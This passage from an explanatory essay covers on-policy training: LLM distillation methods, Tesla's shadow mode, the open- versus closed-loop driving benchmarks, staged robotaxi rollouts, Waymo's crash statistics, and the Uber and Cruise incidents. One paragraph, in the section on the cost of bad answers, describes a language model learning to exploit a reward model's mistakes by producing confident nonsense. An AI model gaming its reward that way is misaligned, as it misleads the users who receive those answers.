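A teacher's marks can also destabilise training. If the teacher gave the student's "plus" a probability of one in a million instead of 0.2, the penalty for that token would rise from 1.5 to 13.7. In *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the usual penalty at random. The chance that a token receives it is the teacher's probability for that token divided by the student's, up to a maximum of 1, which gives 22 per cent for "plus" in the original example. Otherwise, they nudge the student towards the teacher's most likely tokens. They also let the teacher write the opening of some answers. A small model averaged 41.3 per cent on three mathematics benchmarks before training, 46.8 per cent after ordinary on-policy distillation and 49.9 per cent with these changes.

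Another solution is to return to the point before the mistake. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) let the student write until the teacher assigns too low a probability to a step, then trace the problem back to where it seems to have begun. The teacher continues from the last sound step. The training text keeps the student's mistake and adds the teacher's correction after it, so the student has an example of noticing an error and recovering. This raised reasoning scores by about 3 per cent on average.

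Rewinding works better for text than for robots, because deleting the last hundred tokens restores the earlier situation exactly.

### What a bad answer costs

Letting a language model train on its own answers is the least risky form of autonomy considered here, because nobody acts on the practice answers. Even a badly wrong answer harms almost no one. The developer pays for the computing time, and paid raters may have to read unpleasant text, but customers and bystanders are not involved. Recorded answers from a teacher are no safer for the public, so the choice between them and the model's own answers depends on cost and results.

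However, the harm may only be postponed. If a reward model gives high scores to confident nonsense, each practice answer is harmless, but training can make such nonsense a habit that reaches users when the developer releases the model. On-policy practice increases this risk in one respect, because a model that searches widely for high scores is more likely to find the reward model's mistakes. Developers need to test the finished model for such habits before release, with judges other than the reward model used in training.

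Practice can also cause harm when a system acts on what the model writes. Even SCoRe's coding reward requires running the model's programs, and a faulty program can delete files unless developers isolate the computer it runs on. Xie and colleagues point out that on-policy training of agents may require live interaction with an environment at every step. If that environment is a real shopping website rather than a simulated one, the agent can place real orders by mistake.

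The last condition is that nobody relies on the answers. A developer who trains on live users' reactions gets on-policy data about real requests, but those users also receive the model's mistakes. If someone takes the wrong dose of a medicine because of an answer, discarding that answer afterwards doesn't undo the harm.

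## Shadow mode: driving software that predicts but does not steer

In shadow mode, a carmaker runs new driving software without letting it control the car while a person drives. This avoids the risk of the software making practice mistakes on roads that other people are using, a risk that doesn't arise when a language model practises on answers nobody reads. Tesla is the best-known user of this method.

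### What Tesla has disclosed

Companies that test self-driving cars in California report their *disengagements*, the occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode during a test. Tesla reported none for 2017 because it had not tested any car in autonomous mode on the state's public roads. In its letter to the regulator, quoted in Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla said it relied instead on hundreds of thousands of customers' cars, where new features ran in the background without operating the controls. Tesla compared the features' choices with those of Autopilot, its existing driver-assistance system, and with what human drivers did. Electrek reported that for 2019 Tesla declared one autonomous demonstration run of 12.2 miles and again gave shadow mode as a main source of evidence.

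*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, a Tesla patent application by Andrej Karpathy, describes one way a car could choose which recordings to upload, which the 2017 letter did not explain. A *trigger classifier* takes the intermediate output of the car's main network as input and gives the sensor data a score, which helps determine whether the car transmits the data for training. Tesla's cars may not use this method, since a patent application shows only that the company wanted to protect it.

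Karpathy described Tesla's practice more fully in a 2021 talk, which the newsletter Dynamically Typed summarised. Engineers had written 221 triggers for situations worth collecting. They ran a network silently in customers' cars, reviewed its predictions, adjusted the triggers, turned wrong predictions into tests, added similar examples to the dataset and retrained the network. They went through this loop seven times before releasing a new version of Autopilot. The final dataset held a million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects. The labels came from people, radar and networks too slow to run in a car.

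In the loop Karpathy described, retraining happens after the data leave the car, so an individual car probably learns nothing as it drives. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) nevertheless took as definitive Elon Musk's statement that the network watches and learns both when Autopilot is on and when it is off. The emphasis on labelled objects suggests that the loop corrected the software's perception more than its predicted steering. Tesla told the regulator that it compared its features with human driving, but not how it measured a disagreement or whether a disagreement over steering was enough to trigger an upload.

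### What a silent policy can and cannot reveal

Shadow mode is good at finding objects the software missed. If radar detects a stationary lorry and the camera network does not, engineers have an example to label. Shadow mode also exposes wrong predictions about other road users. If the network predicts that a car in the next lane will stay there, and the car cuts in two seconds later, the recording shows what the network should have predicted, so nobody has to label it.

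Disagreements with the driver are harder to interpret. If the software would have kept going where the driver braked, it may have missed a hazard, or the driver may have slowed down to read a street sign.

None of these recordings shows where the silent policy's own actions would have led. Suppose a policy holds the steering wheel a quarter of a degree too far to the left. In a typical car this bends a straight path into a very wide circle, with a radius R of about 10 kilometres. At a speed v of 20 metres a second (72 km/h), the car's sideways drift after t seconds is roughly

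d = v²t² / (2R) = 0.02 t² metres.

If the policy were steering, the car would be 2 centimetres from where the human would have been after one second, 18 after three and 50 after five. In a lane 3.6 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide would start to cross the line after 6.7 seconds. In shadow mode the human keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so every recorded moment shows the same tiny, harmless-looking error.

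Now suppose a second policy has the same bias but also steers back towards the centre as the car drifts, strongly enough to cancel the bias once the car is 10 centimetres off. The car would settle 10 centimetres left of centre and stay in its lane. The two policies produce identical records in shadow mode as long as the human drives down the middle.

Engineers could find a constant bias like this one by averaging the errors with their direction included, since the errors all point left. But they still wouldn't know which of the two policies they had. Human drivers wander a little, which gives some evidence about small corrections, though they seldom drift far enough to show what the policy would do with a wheel on the line.

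Shadow mode also can't show how other people would have responded to the software's driving. If the software would have pulled out in front of a van but the human driver waited, the recording only shows the van driving past, so we can't tell whether the van's driver would have braked in time.

### Do scores on recordings predict driving?

Shadow mode is a form of *open-loop testing*, which scores a policy's choices on recorded situations. In *closed-loop testing*, the policy's choices determine what happens next. Open-loop tests are much cheaper and easier to repeat, so developers want to know whether a better open-loop score means better driving.

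A better score in shadow mode often doesn't mean better driving if the score is just the distance between the policy's planned path and the human's. On 10,000 recorded examples, Bansal and colleagues found that their cloned network matched the expert's path more closely than their final network did, even though the final network drove far better. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, found a similar problem with networks that predict the movements of other road users. More accurate predictions did not always lead to better driving, and some networks with up to 86 per cent fewer parameters worked as well or better.

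Newer open-loop tests score safety and progress instead of distance from the human's path. In May 2026, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, examined whether one of these, NAVSIM, predicts results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test. NAVSIM asks for a four-second plan from one recorded moment and gives it the score

NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) / 12.

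NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, TTC whether it keeps a safe time gap before any collision, C comfort, and EP progress along the route. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths regardless of the car's plan. In Bench2Drive, the policy drives 220 short routes in a simulator where other vehicles react. The score for each route is the share completed, multiplied by penalties such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle.

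The researchers, who work at Bosch, gathered published results for 15 methods rather than running new driving tests. Eight of the methods had complete scores on both benchmarks.

| Method | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
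| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |

They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods. ρ is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For these eight methods, Σd² is 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/504 = 0.90. For the older measure, distance from the human's path, the correlation was −0.36 across a separate set of seven methods. A useful error measure would have a correlation near −1, and one as weak as −0.36 could easily be chance.

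NAVSIM therefore separates strong methods from weak ones fairly well, but it is less helpful for choosing among the leaders, which developers often need to do. Of the 28 pairs of methods, three change order between the benchmarks, and all three pairs are within the top five on NAVSIM. The correlation among those five methods is only 0.60.

SafeDrive accounts for two of the three reversals. It scored best of the eight methods at avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping safe gaps, but came fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, because closed-loop tests penalize slow driving. They also find that progress was the best single predictor of closed-loop results (ρ = 0.83) and that collision avoidance was the worst (ρ = 0.45).

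This explanation of SafeDrive's result is doubtful. SafeDrive scored 84.3 for progress, higher than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two methods that overtook it. Also, according to the paper, the version of Bench2Drive used for these scores reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it from the driving score.

Wang and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, a *snowball effect*. A policy that drives slightly too slowly loses about 2 per cent over four seconds, but over a longer route it may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time.

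The sample is small, and the eight methods differ in their sensors, networks and training data. Running the same model twice can change its driving score by about five points, and SparseDriveV2 leads DriveSuprim by only six. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, October 2026) describes a further weakness in Bench2Drive. The benchmark's standard controller can replace a model's steering with steering towards the next point on the route, and in some scenarios does so in more than half of all frames. This hides the compounding errors that a closed-loop test should expose. With the replacement switched off, UniAD's driving score on ten routes fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while the score of another model, VAD, hardly changed. A dummy policy that ignored its cameras and drove towards the route points at a constant speed scored 48.6.

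UniAD was already last in the May comparison, so lowering its score would leave the correlation at 0.90. But Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested only UniAD and VAD, and similar corrections to the other seven methods could change the ranking.

### One family of models or several

Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), as finding that open-loop error and closed-loop failures fall together within one family of models, but that this relation does not hold across families. The Waymo researchers tested only the first claim. They trained models of a single design, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of human driving. In 30-second simulations, models trained with more computing power failed less often, and their open-loop errors fell similarly.

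The Waymo researchers point to earlier studies in which open-loop gains did not carry over to driving. Those studies compared models that differed in design, size and training goal, any of which could have obscured the relation between open-loop scores and driving performance. Waymo's result may also slightly overstate how well open-loop scores predict driving. Its closed-loop test counted a simulated drive as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human had, so the test itself partly measured imitation.

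A developer who enlarges an existing model therefore has some reason to trust a better open-loop score, but one who is choosing between two designs should test both by having them drive.

A model with a high open-loop score can also fail at basic tasks. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., November 2026) tested whether leading models could make an ordinary turn at a junction. On NAVSIM's recorded turns, four models produced successful plans 86 to 95 per cent of the time. When the same models drove through turns in three photorealistic simulators, they passed 9 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. Most failures did not involve other vehicles, and the car often left the road.

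Small errors in direction seem to explain many of these failures. Gao and colleagues chose turns that three models normally passed and rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. Each model then failed between a fifth and a third of the turns, though only when the car was rotated to one side. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused one failure in 176 runs. On failed turns, they also rotated each of the model's plans to cancel the car's error in direction, usually by less than 2 degrees. The car then passed about half of these turns. In shadow mode, a human driver would have corrected the car's direction, so nobody would have seen that the policy failed to do so.

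*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes a compromise, which the second version of NAVSIM uses. Developers prepare extra camera views near the recorded path in advance and score the policy's plans from those views too. This tests recovery with little computation, but as Gao and colleagues point out, the policy still never receives a view that its own plan produced.

### Inventing the errors: ChauffeurNet

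Developers can also create the missing examples of recovery artificially, as Bansal and colleagues did in 2018 by distorting journeys used to train ChauffeurNet. This was easy because the network received a drawing of the road from above instead of camera images. Other software made the drawing from the sensor data, and moving a car in a drawing is much simpler than moving one in a photograph.

Bansal and colleagues gave the distorted journeys a tenth of the weight of real ones in training so that the network would not learn to swerve. They also added penalties for planned paths that overlapped another vehicle or the edge of the road. For a random half of the examples, they trained the network on these penalties alone, without imitation.

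They then started a simulated car off centre and pointing the wrong way on the approach to a bend, in 20 variations. The cloned network recovered in none of them. A version trained on distorted journeys recovered in the half with lower starting speeds, and the final network, which later drove a real car, recovered in all 20. In another test, the final network hit a parked car in 10 per cent of runs, while the earlier versions did so in about half.

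The network learned to recover without putting the public at risk. But the distortions showed only brief departures from a good path. Like noise added to an expert's actions, they didn't cover errors such as hesitating at a junction until the gap in traffic has closed. Other vehicles also kept to their recorded movements, so the network could not learn how people respond to it. Bansal and colleagues expected merging and other highly interactive manoeuvres to require exploration in a simulator with realistic road users.

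### Letting the policy err in a rebuilt world

Current methods let the policy make its own mistakes in a simulator built from recordings of real drives. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) used two such simulators to train openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software. The first estimates the distance to everything in a recorded image, then redraws the image from wherever the policy has steered the car. The second is a *world model*, a network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's movements.

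Training also requires an example of what the policy should have done. A separate network provides one by planning a human-like path from the policy's current position to where the human driver ended up a few seconds later in the recording. This network takes the role of DAgger's expert, so nobody has to label the policy's mistakes by hand.

Goff and colleagues compared three policies in a different simulator from the ones used in training.

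| Training data | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane changes completed | Average error on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Own rollouts, redrawn images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| Own rollouts, generated images | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The policy with the lowest open-loop error was by far the worst driver. The company released the other two to a group of 500 users, who made about 87,000 trips in two months. The software steered, a conventional system controlled speed, and the driver supervised. Users kept the software on for about half the distance they drove, which suggests they found it useful but is little evidence of how often it made mistakes.

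Redrawn images work only within about 4 metres of the recorded path. Everything else in the scene happens as recorded, so a neighbouring driver doesn't react if the policy swerves towards them. Visual flaws also grow as the policy strays further from the path. The policy can learn to judge its position from these flaws, which won't exist on a real road. To counter this, Goff and colleagues limited how much information the policy could take from each image. The world model has weaknesses too. For example, when they instructed it to move the car half a metre sideways, its images showed a smaller movement.

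Simulated traffic can teach a driving policy the wrong behaviour even when a network controls that traffic. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) gives the example of a car that stops as the light turns yellow and is hit by a simulated vehicle that fails to stop behind it. A policy trained on such collisions could learn not to stop at junctions. *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, which presents a generative simulator, adds that simulators reconstructed from recordings struggle with new or fast-changing scenes, often the ones that would be most dangerous to practise on real roads.

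Gao and colleagues compared a policy's own errors with invented ones. They started with openpilot's lane-keeping model, which comma.ai did not design for turning at junctions, and retrained 5 per cent of its parameters. Training on recorded human driving raised its pass rate on turns in one simulator from 19 to 51 per cent. They then applied DAgger, which adds examples from the policy's own driving, and labelled each position with a path back to the human's line. This raised the rate to 76 per cent. Pass rates also rose in two simulators not used for training. Without the examples from the policy's own driving, the rates were 9 to 15 points lower in the three simulators.

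Next they pushed the car off its line at junctions and trained the policy on the recovery, much as Bansal and colleagues had done with drawings. The policy handled 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a version that had trained equally long without them. But the policy got no better at the turns it drove by itself, and in one simulator it got worse. This suggests that invented errors are a poor substitute for the errors a policy actually makes. However, this policy had already practised on its own errors, so invented ones might still help a policy that has only copied humans.

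Practice in a simulator may still not prepare a policy for the road. For five of the models in the study, developers had used one of the three simulators for training or to report results. On average, these models passed 64 per cent of turns in their familiar simulator and 36 per cent in the other two. Some of what they learned, or what their developers selected for, seems specific to a single simulator. Developers can find out how much carries over to real traffic only by letting the software steer there, as Tesla now does in its supervised and driverless services.

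## Removing the human driver in stages: Waymo and Tesla

Driving software can injure people when it makes mistakes in real traffic, so Waymo and Tesla have extended its autonomy in stages. In each city, Waymo starts with paid specialists behind the wheel and removes them before the public rides. Tesla first gave its software to ordinary customers, who must watch it while it drives, and later ran cars with nobody at the wheel.

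### Waymo opens one city at a time

In a new city, Waymo first maps the streets and tests its cars with a trained specialist in the driver's seat. It then removes the specialist and carries only its own employees. Next it accepts members of the public from a waiting list, and finally anyone with the app.

Waymo took San Diego and Tampa through the later stages in about three months. On 8 July 2026, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that driverless rides for employees would soon begin in San Diego, Tampa, Denver and Las Vegas. Aere's *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (2026) reports that the San Diego service received its final approval in August. By September, when Waymo published *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), tens of thousands of people in each city had signed up. On 14 October, another *From the road* post (2026) announced that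 San Diego and Tampa were open to everyone. Waymo kept a waiting list in Dallas for longer, from February to August, and nearly 150,000 people rode there in that time.

Waymo also repeats the stages for new kinds of road and new vehicles. *From the road* (2026), in its August announcement about Dallas, describes driverless testing on freeways as the last step before offering the public freeway rides. When Waymo began using the Hyundai IONIQ 5, it put specialists behind the wheel of those cars, although it was already running driverless services in other vehicles.

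Admitting riders gradually protects passengers more than anyone else. A driverless car with an employee inside is as dangerous to a cyclist as the same car with a customer inside. The risk to other road users depends on how many cars there are, where they go and how fast they drive. Some regulators limit the number of cars. Nevada will let Waymo run up to 1,000 driverless cars and Tesla up to 5,000 in the county around Las Vegas, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). Tesla's limit covers the first 12 months of its permit.

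### Tesla starts with its customers

Tesla's main product of this kind, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, brakes and accelerates while the car's owner watches the road and takes over if necessary. In July 2025 Tesla was running a small robotaxi test in Austin, Texas, with safety monitors on board, according to investingLive's *Tesla has not applied for required robotaxi permits in California* (2025). That month it started a second service in the San Francisco Bay Area. NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock* describes this as a chauffeur service, because a human driver sits at the wheel and uses the same supervised software as customers.

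Tesla told California's regulators in February 2026 that both services relied on human drivers in the car and on remote operators, according to The News Wheel's *Tesla Is Not Running a Robotaxi Service in California, State Regulator Confirms*. It went further in Texas on 3 September 2026, when it began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, two-seat cars with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an audit the same day to examine how Tesla certified the car under federal safety standards, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The next day NHTSA said it was evaluating the rollout, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout*. By mid-November the car was running in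 several US cities and Tesla was offering it for sale, according to AFP's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026).

The Cybercab makes it harder to go back a stage. If Waymo loses confidence in its software, it can return a specialist to the driver's seat. Tesla would have to fit temporary controls or take the Cybercabs off the road.

### California's three permits

California requires a similar sequence. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and *deployment*, which means offering the cars for public use. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a company must complete these phases in order and drive at least 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 miles for heavy lorries. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*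 (2026) adds that the company must prepare a *safety case*, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

A California DMV permit to test with a driver covers every public road in the state, while a driverless permit covers a particular area and set of conditions. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses passenger services, and a company needs the matching DMV permit before it can apply, according to a briefing from SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency. Waymo received seven approvals between 2014 and 2023 and logged more than 13 million test miles, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*. In early 2026 Tesla held only the DMV permit to test with a driver and had not applied for the others.

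Fifty thousand miles per testing phase is too few to show that a car is safe. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities are in about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.19 per 50,000 miles. If crashes occur independently, an average human driver would have an 83 per cent chance of finishing a phase without an injury crash. A driver who crashed ten times as often would still have a 15 per cent chance. The safety case and the data that companies must report therefore matter more than the distance.

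### Training or validation?

A driverless car on a public road produces on-policy data, but the company may not train on them. Waymo's announcements mostly describe road driving as validation of software it has already trained. *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) explains that in each new city Waymo compares the car's performance with an established baseline and looks for local peculiarities. Waymo then refines the software "as needed", which it says happens less with every city. The data also feed a wider cycle of simulation, road tests and software releases. Some road data therefore reach training, but the post doesn't give the proportion or separate the car's own mistakes from unusual scenes that any driver would have met.

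In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo's software mispredicted where it would go. The company changed the software and later issued a recall of 444 cars to record the fix. A car with a human at the wheel would have revealed the same error if it had met that truck, so the driverless cars helped mainly by driving enough miles to meet it.

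In the loop that Karpathy described in 2021, Tesla used customers' cars mainly to find scenes worth labelling. Takeovers could also supply corrections, as they do for robots, but a car's owner may intervene just to overtake sooner or choose a different parking space. Tesla's safety page covers how the company compares crash rates, which is separate from how it trains its driving system. In these accounts, neither Waymo nor Tesla attributes a fall in crashes to training on the policy's own mistakes.

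### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its safety data page, Waymo compares its crashes over that distance with an estimate for average human drivers in the same places.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
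|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The 95 per cent reduction means 55 fewer crashes than the benchmark predicts, which implies that Waymo's cars were in about three such crashes when human drivers would have been in about 58. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for a count as small as three is 0.6 to 8.8, so even if the benchmark is exactly right, the reduction could be anywhere between 85 and 99 per cent.

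Waymo's researchers built the benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo used, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense city streets have more crashes per mile than suburbs.

The human crash rate also has to be measured in crashed vehicles per mile, because Waymo counts crashes for its own cars. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so using crashes per mile for human drivers would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous by comparison.

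Police records also miss some crashes. NHTSA estimates that drivers fail to report 32 per cent of those with injuries, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to compensate. Without that adjustment, the human benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

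Other differences are harder to remove. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities has much snow. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars, so the comparison is a reasonable estimate of what happens when Waymo replaces typical driving. A sober, attentive person in a new car would be a tougher standard. The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where 404 were expected, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, where 169 were expected. These counts ignore fault, so they include crashes in which a human driver hit a Waymo from behind.

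*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed version of this analysis, covering 56.7 million driverless miles to the end of January 2025. The rates for all three outcomes were significantly below the benchmark, and none of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common. Injury crashes at junctions were 96 per cent rarer (range 87 to 99 per cent). The study comes from Waymo's own research programme and uses the company's mileage figures, but the crash reports are public, so others can check the counts. Peer review covered the method and the first fifth of the miles, but could not cover later software or roads that the cars had not yet used.

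There are too few miles to draw a firm conclusion about deaths alone. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so 271 million miles of average driving would involve only about three deaths.

Waymo's reported advantage over human drivers has also grown. In November 2025, Waymo announced "11 times fewer" serious-injury collisions than human drivers, a reduction of 91 per cent, and the latest figure is 95 per cent. The increase is weak evidence of learning from mistakes, because a single extra crash would lower the latest figure by almost two points, and the software, the cars and the mix of cities may all have changed between the two dates.

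### Why Tesla's crash counts don't give a rate

In November 2025 Tesla reported one major collision for about every 5.1 million miles driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), compared with its estimate of one per 700,000 miles for the average US driver. The Full Self-Driving figure is for the software and a human driver together. It leaves out software mistakes that the human corrected in time to prevent a crash, so it doesn't show how the software would perform alone.

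Tesla estimates the national average from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Its own count of major collisions depends more on whether airbags or similar restraints deployed, and many crashes that require towing don't set off an airbag. This difference probably makes Tesla look safer by comparison. Tesla splits the national average into highway and other driving using the proportions from its own manually driven cars. It acknowledges that these assumptions could make the average too high or too low.

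Tesla therefore puts more weight on comparing its cars with the software on and off. This removes differences in vehicles and in how the cars record crashes, but owners still choose when to use the software. If they switch it off in heavy rain or on confusing streets, manual driving will look worse because it includes the harder miles.

The main public evidence on driverless cars is the crash reports that NHTSA requires from companies. The Cybercab was in eight crashes in about its first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). That would be 20 crashes per million miles if the cars had driven 400,000 miles by then, but 2 per million if they had driven 4 million. Even if the mileage were known, the true rate could be less than half or almost twice the measured one, because eight crashes is a small count.

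That rate is also not comparable with the police figures for human drivers, because companies must report any contact that allegedly causes damage, while NHTSA estimates that people don't report 60 per cent of crashes that cause only property damage. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported crashes, the collision changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile an hour. A fair comparison must account for the distance driven and the severity of each crash, and cover similar roads.

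Missing details can also hide the cause of a single crash. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, October 2026) reported that a Tesla had crossed a highway median and killed a man. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was on, but the published version was redacted, so outsiders can't tell from it alone what the software did or whether the driver had time to stop it.

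### People watch reliable machines badly

Supervision protects the public only if the supervisor notices the mistake. In the 1940s, after Britain's air force found that radar operators were missing submarines, Norman Mackworth tested how well people monitor for rare events. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more after the first half-hour. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers who automate a task often leave people to monitor it, which people do badly, and take away the practice they need to take over.

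Driver assistance has a similar effect. In 2021 researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on 20 drivers who each used a car with assistance for a month. Drivers whose car could keep itself in its lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start.

A different MIT group, led by Lex Fridman, found no such decline. It examined thousands of cases in which Tesla owners had switched off Autopilot and found that they generally remained alert enough to handle difficult situations. The group suggested that drivers stayed alert partly because they had learned the system's limits. If so, drivers could become less alert as the software improves.

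If drivers pay less attention as the software improves, safety could improve much less than the software does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car needs the driver to intervene once every 10 miles and the driver misses 1 per cent of those moments. The car will have one uncorrected failure per 1,000 miles. Now suppose the software improves so that the car needs an intervention only once every 10,000 miles, but the driver has stopped paying attention and misses 30 per cent. Uncorrected failures fall to one per 33,000 miles or so. The car is about 33 times safer, but it would have been 1,000 times safer if the driver had stayed as attentive as before.

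A death in Tempe, Arizona, shows how supervision can fail. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 miles an hour, and could have stopped within about 30 metres by braking hard. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing.

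The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. Investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Uber had recently cut the crew of each car from two to one. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had programmed that software to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

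Herzberg died as a result of these decisions. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. The fault lay in how the software tracked pedestrians and predicted their movements, so engineers could probably have found it more safely by running the software on recordings of people crossing mid-block, or by pushing a dummy across a closed track.

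Around 2013 Google, where Waymo began, lent employees cars that could drive themselves on freeways and filmed the employees inside. Some used their phones or put on make-up, and one fell asleep. Google concluded that it couldn't rely on people to supervise the cars, so it gave up on that product and aimed to remove the driver altogether. That avoids the problem of inattentive customers, but the specialists who test each new car, or the cars in each new city, still have to stay alert.

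### How regulators take a stage back

Removing the driver in stages limits harm only if someone can reverse a stage. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet while the agency investigated.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. The CPUC also suspended Cruise's passenger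 service, and its *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* still lists a Cruise permit as suspended.

Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the DMV had in effect sent it back to the first stage. The company recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a crash like this one. Engineers could have found the need for this correction in a simulator, but only if somebody had thought to simulate a person under the car. Cruise resumed testing in other states with people at the wheel, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work at the end of 2024.

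Cruise's suspension also shows how much regulators depend on what companies tell them. The DMV accused Cruise of failing to disclose the dragging at their first meeting, and a regulator that sees only part of an incident can't judge which stage is appropriate.

The rules adopted in 2026 let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or weather conditions without closing the whole service. On 17 November it ordered Waymo off California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. An "imminent hazard" is one of the grounds on which the DMV may revoke a permit, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The order doesn't contradict Waymo's safety record, because the human benchmark leaves out freeways,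 and a company can have strong evidence of safety on city streets but much weaker evidence for freeway construction zones.

### The people who didn't volunteer

Waymo passengers choose to ride in the cars, but pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers haven't agreed to share the streets with them and can't avoid them without avoiding the streets. Van de Poel's concern about social experiments without consent applies to these people, as it did to Herzberg.

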